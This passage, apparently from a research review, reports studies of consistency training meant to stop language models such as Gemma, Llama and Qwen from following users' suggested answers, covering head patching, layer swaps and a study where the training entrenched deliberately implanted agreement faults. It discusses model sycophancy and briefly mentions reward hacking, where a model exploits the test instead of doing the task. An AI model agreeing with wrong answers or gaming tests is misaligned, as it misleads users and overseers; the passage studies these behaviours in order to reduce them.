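Training does not seem to have dismantled the heads that carry cues. Gupta and colleagues patched the heads they had identified beforehand, seven in Gemma and three in Llama. This corrected 84% to 91% of the errors that remained after training in Gemma and 60% to 81% in Llama, much as in the untrained models. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%.

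Most of these errors came from cues absent from training, so the result partly shows that the heads still carry cues that training barely affected. But patching also corrected most of the remaining errors from suggested answers. Llama had only 5 such errors after RMCT, while Gemma had 72 after ACT, and patching corrected 92% of Gemma's. The test covered only errors that remained after training, so it provides no evidence about questions on which the training had worked.

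To find where the training had worked, the researchers used a *layer swap*. They divided each model's layers into four blocks and copied the trained attention weights for one block into the untrained model. The table shows how much of the trained model's improvement each mixed model reproduced:

| Copied layers | Gemma: BCT | Gemma: ACT | Gemma: AttCT | Llama: BCT | Llama: ACT | Llama: AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
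| Earliest | 49% | 49% | 60% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Just before the heads | 71% | 51% | 60% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| Containing the heads | 29% | 38% | 18% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| After the heads | 3% | 2% | 0% | 25% | 8% | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because either of two blocks can be enough to correct the same answer. Most of the change occurs before the heads, so training seems to reduce what reaches them. In Llama after BCT, however, the layers after the heads can account for a quarter of the improvement. The researchers had predicted less than 15%, though the estimate's uncertainty range includes 15%. The swap can't locate RMCT's effect because RMCT also trained weights outside the attention layers.

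Attention in Gemma fits this account for ACT and AttCT. On questions where the training stopped Gemma from following the suggestion, the reader heads in the circuit's earliest layers attended to it about 20% less, compared with a drop of 2% or less where Gemma still followed it. But this is a correlation, and it disappears when all six kinds of cue are pooled.

Earlier studies had concluded that BCT leads to a different solution from ACT. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that the distance between cued and uncued activations increased during BCT, while ACT barely moved the model towards BCT's target replies. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and AttCT act along one shared linear pathway in the residual stream, and that BCT learns a different direction. Both findings are compatible with the patching results, because two methods could change the activations in different ways while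 the same heads still write the answer.

Since the heads remain, later training might restore their influence. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models on 2,000 ordinary assistant examples. Llama's rate of following suggestions rose from 24% to 43% after ACT and from 4% to 19% after RMCT, but it also rose from 56% to 70% in the Llama without consistency training. Much of the increase after ACT and RMCT may therefore be a general effect of the fine-tuning.

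### Failed attempts to make training selective

A model might learn when to accept a suggestion if the training targets sometimes agreed with it. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a variant called *Bayes-BCT*, which treats the suggestion as evidence that is right with probability $r$, updates the answer probabilities accordingly, and samples the target from them.

Suppose a model gives C a probability of 60%, B 20%, and A and D 10% each, and the user suggests B. With $r$ = 0.8, Bayes' rule weights B by 0.8 and each other option by 0.2/3. The target is then B with probability

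$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.8}{0.20 \times 0.8 + 0.80 \times 0.2/3} = 0.75.$$

If the model had given B a probability of only 2%, the target would be B about 20% of the time. The suggestion should therefore have the most effect when the model is unsure.

Another variant, *gold-gated BCT*, used the correct answers. It kept the model's own answer if that was right, replaced a wrong answer if the suggestion was right, and dropped all other questions. The researchers called a method selective if following of correct suggestions fell by at most half as much as following of wrong ones. The table shows both drops in Gemma, in percentage points:

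| Training | Drop for wrong suggestions | Drop for correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30 | 38 |
| Bayes-BCT, $r$ = 0.8 | 19 | 28 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 23 | 24 |

Both variants mainly weakened the training. In Llama, neither clearly reduced the following of wrong suggestions.

The failure of Bayes-BCT is limited evidence about what models can learn, because only 20% of the training suggestions were correct, while the targets were based on an assumed rate of 80%. Gold-gated BCT is the fairer test, but it had few examples in which a correct suggestion fixed a wrong answer.

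Reducing attention to the cue directly, without training, has the same drawback. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues multiplied Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggestion by 0.1 in every layer. This removed 75% of the extra errors that wrong suggestions caused and 76% of the extra correct answers that right ones produced. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

Gemma is already poor at distinguishing reliable suggestions from unreliable ones. When a user wrote "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option, Gemma chose it 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the suggestion. Scaling also requires knowing which text is the cue, so users can't apply it to an accidental pattern they haven't noticed in their examples.

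### Cues that are right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained Qwen3-4B on questions with claims such as "90% of people choose B". The claims were right half the time, so the cue was uninformative. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, added a reward for resisting a wrong claim, and penalized following one. Agreeing with a correct claim brought no extra reward.

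The mix of right and wrong claims in training affects what the model learns. When Wang and colleagues trained only with wrong claims, the model partly learned to avoid whatever the claim recommended. It kept its answer more often when a claim was wrong (84% of the time, up from 64%) but less often when the claim was right (71%, down from 90%).

With balanced training, accuracy changed as follows. The test questions came from new subjects, and the validation questions came from the training subjects.

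| Questions | No claim | Correct claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Test, after training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Validation, before training | 66.2% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
| Validation, after training | 80.8% | 78.3% | 68.7% |

Training raised accuracy in every column, but the evidence that the model learned when to trust a claim is mixed. On the test questions, the model seems to have gained the selectivity that consistency training failed to produce. A correct claim still raised accuracy by about 7 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 1 point, compared with 7 before training. On the validation questions, a correct claim no longer helped, and a wrong one lowered accuracy by 12 points, compared with 3 before training.

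Wang and colleagues didn't intend the training to teach that either, because they wanted the model to ignore the claims. Each of their test questions has two options, so a claim that is right half the time carries no information. With four options, the same claim would be right more often than a random guess, so a model unsure of the answer would gain by following it.

Chua and colleagues applied the same idea inside the prompt, using mixed demonstrations that reduced GPT-3.5's errors on the bets. Training on such demonstrations might make the improvement last, but none of these studies tried it or looked for its effect on the attention heads.

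### Consistency can entrench a fault

All forms of consistency training take the model's uncued behaviour as the standard, so they can preserve its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models faults on purpose and then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. To create one fault, they trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, using only examples where the user was right. As with the squares, those examples fitted both "check the answer" and "agree with the user".

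The models then often confirmed wrong answers, and consistency training made this worse by an average of 18.8 percentage points for ACT and 10.0 for BCT. ACT's effect was consistent across runs, while BCT's varied. The same two methods reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits the test instead of doing the task, by 55.2 and 48.5 points.

Africa and Mani attribute the increase in agreement to the training targets, which were the models' own replies to uncued prompts. The models were already so inclined to agree that these replies often agreed too readily as well. Consistency training raised excessive agreement by 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in instruction-tuned ones. The problem is therefore less pressing for an ordinary assistant, but relevant to a developer who applies consistency training before other tuning.

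The choice of standard would matter especially for the bets. An experimenter could use the mixed demonstrations as the uncued prompt, but GPT-3.5's remaining errors with that prompt all agreed with the result. Training the model to reproduce its answers to that prompt would teach it those errors too.
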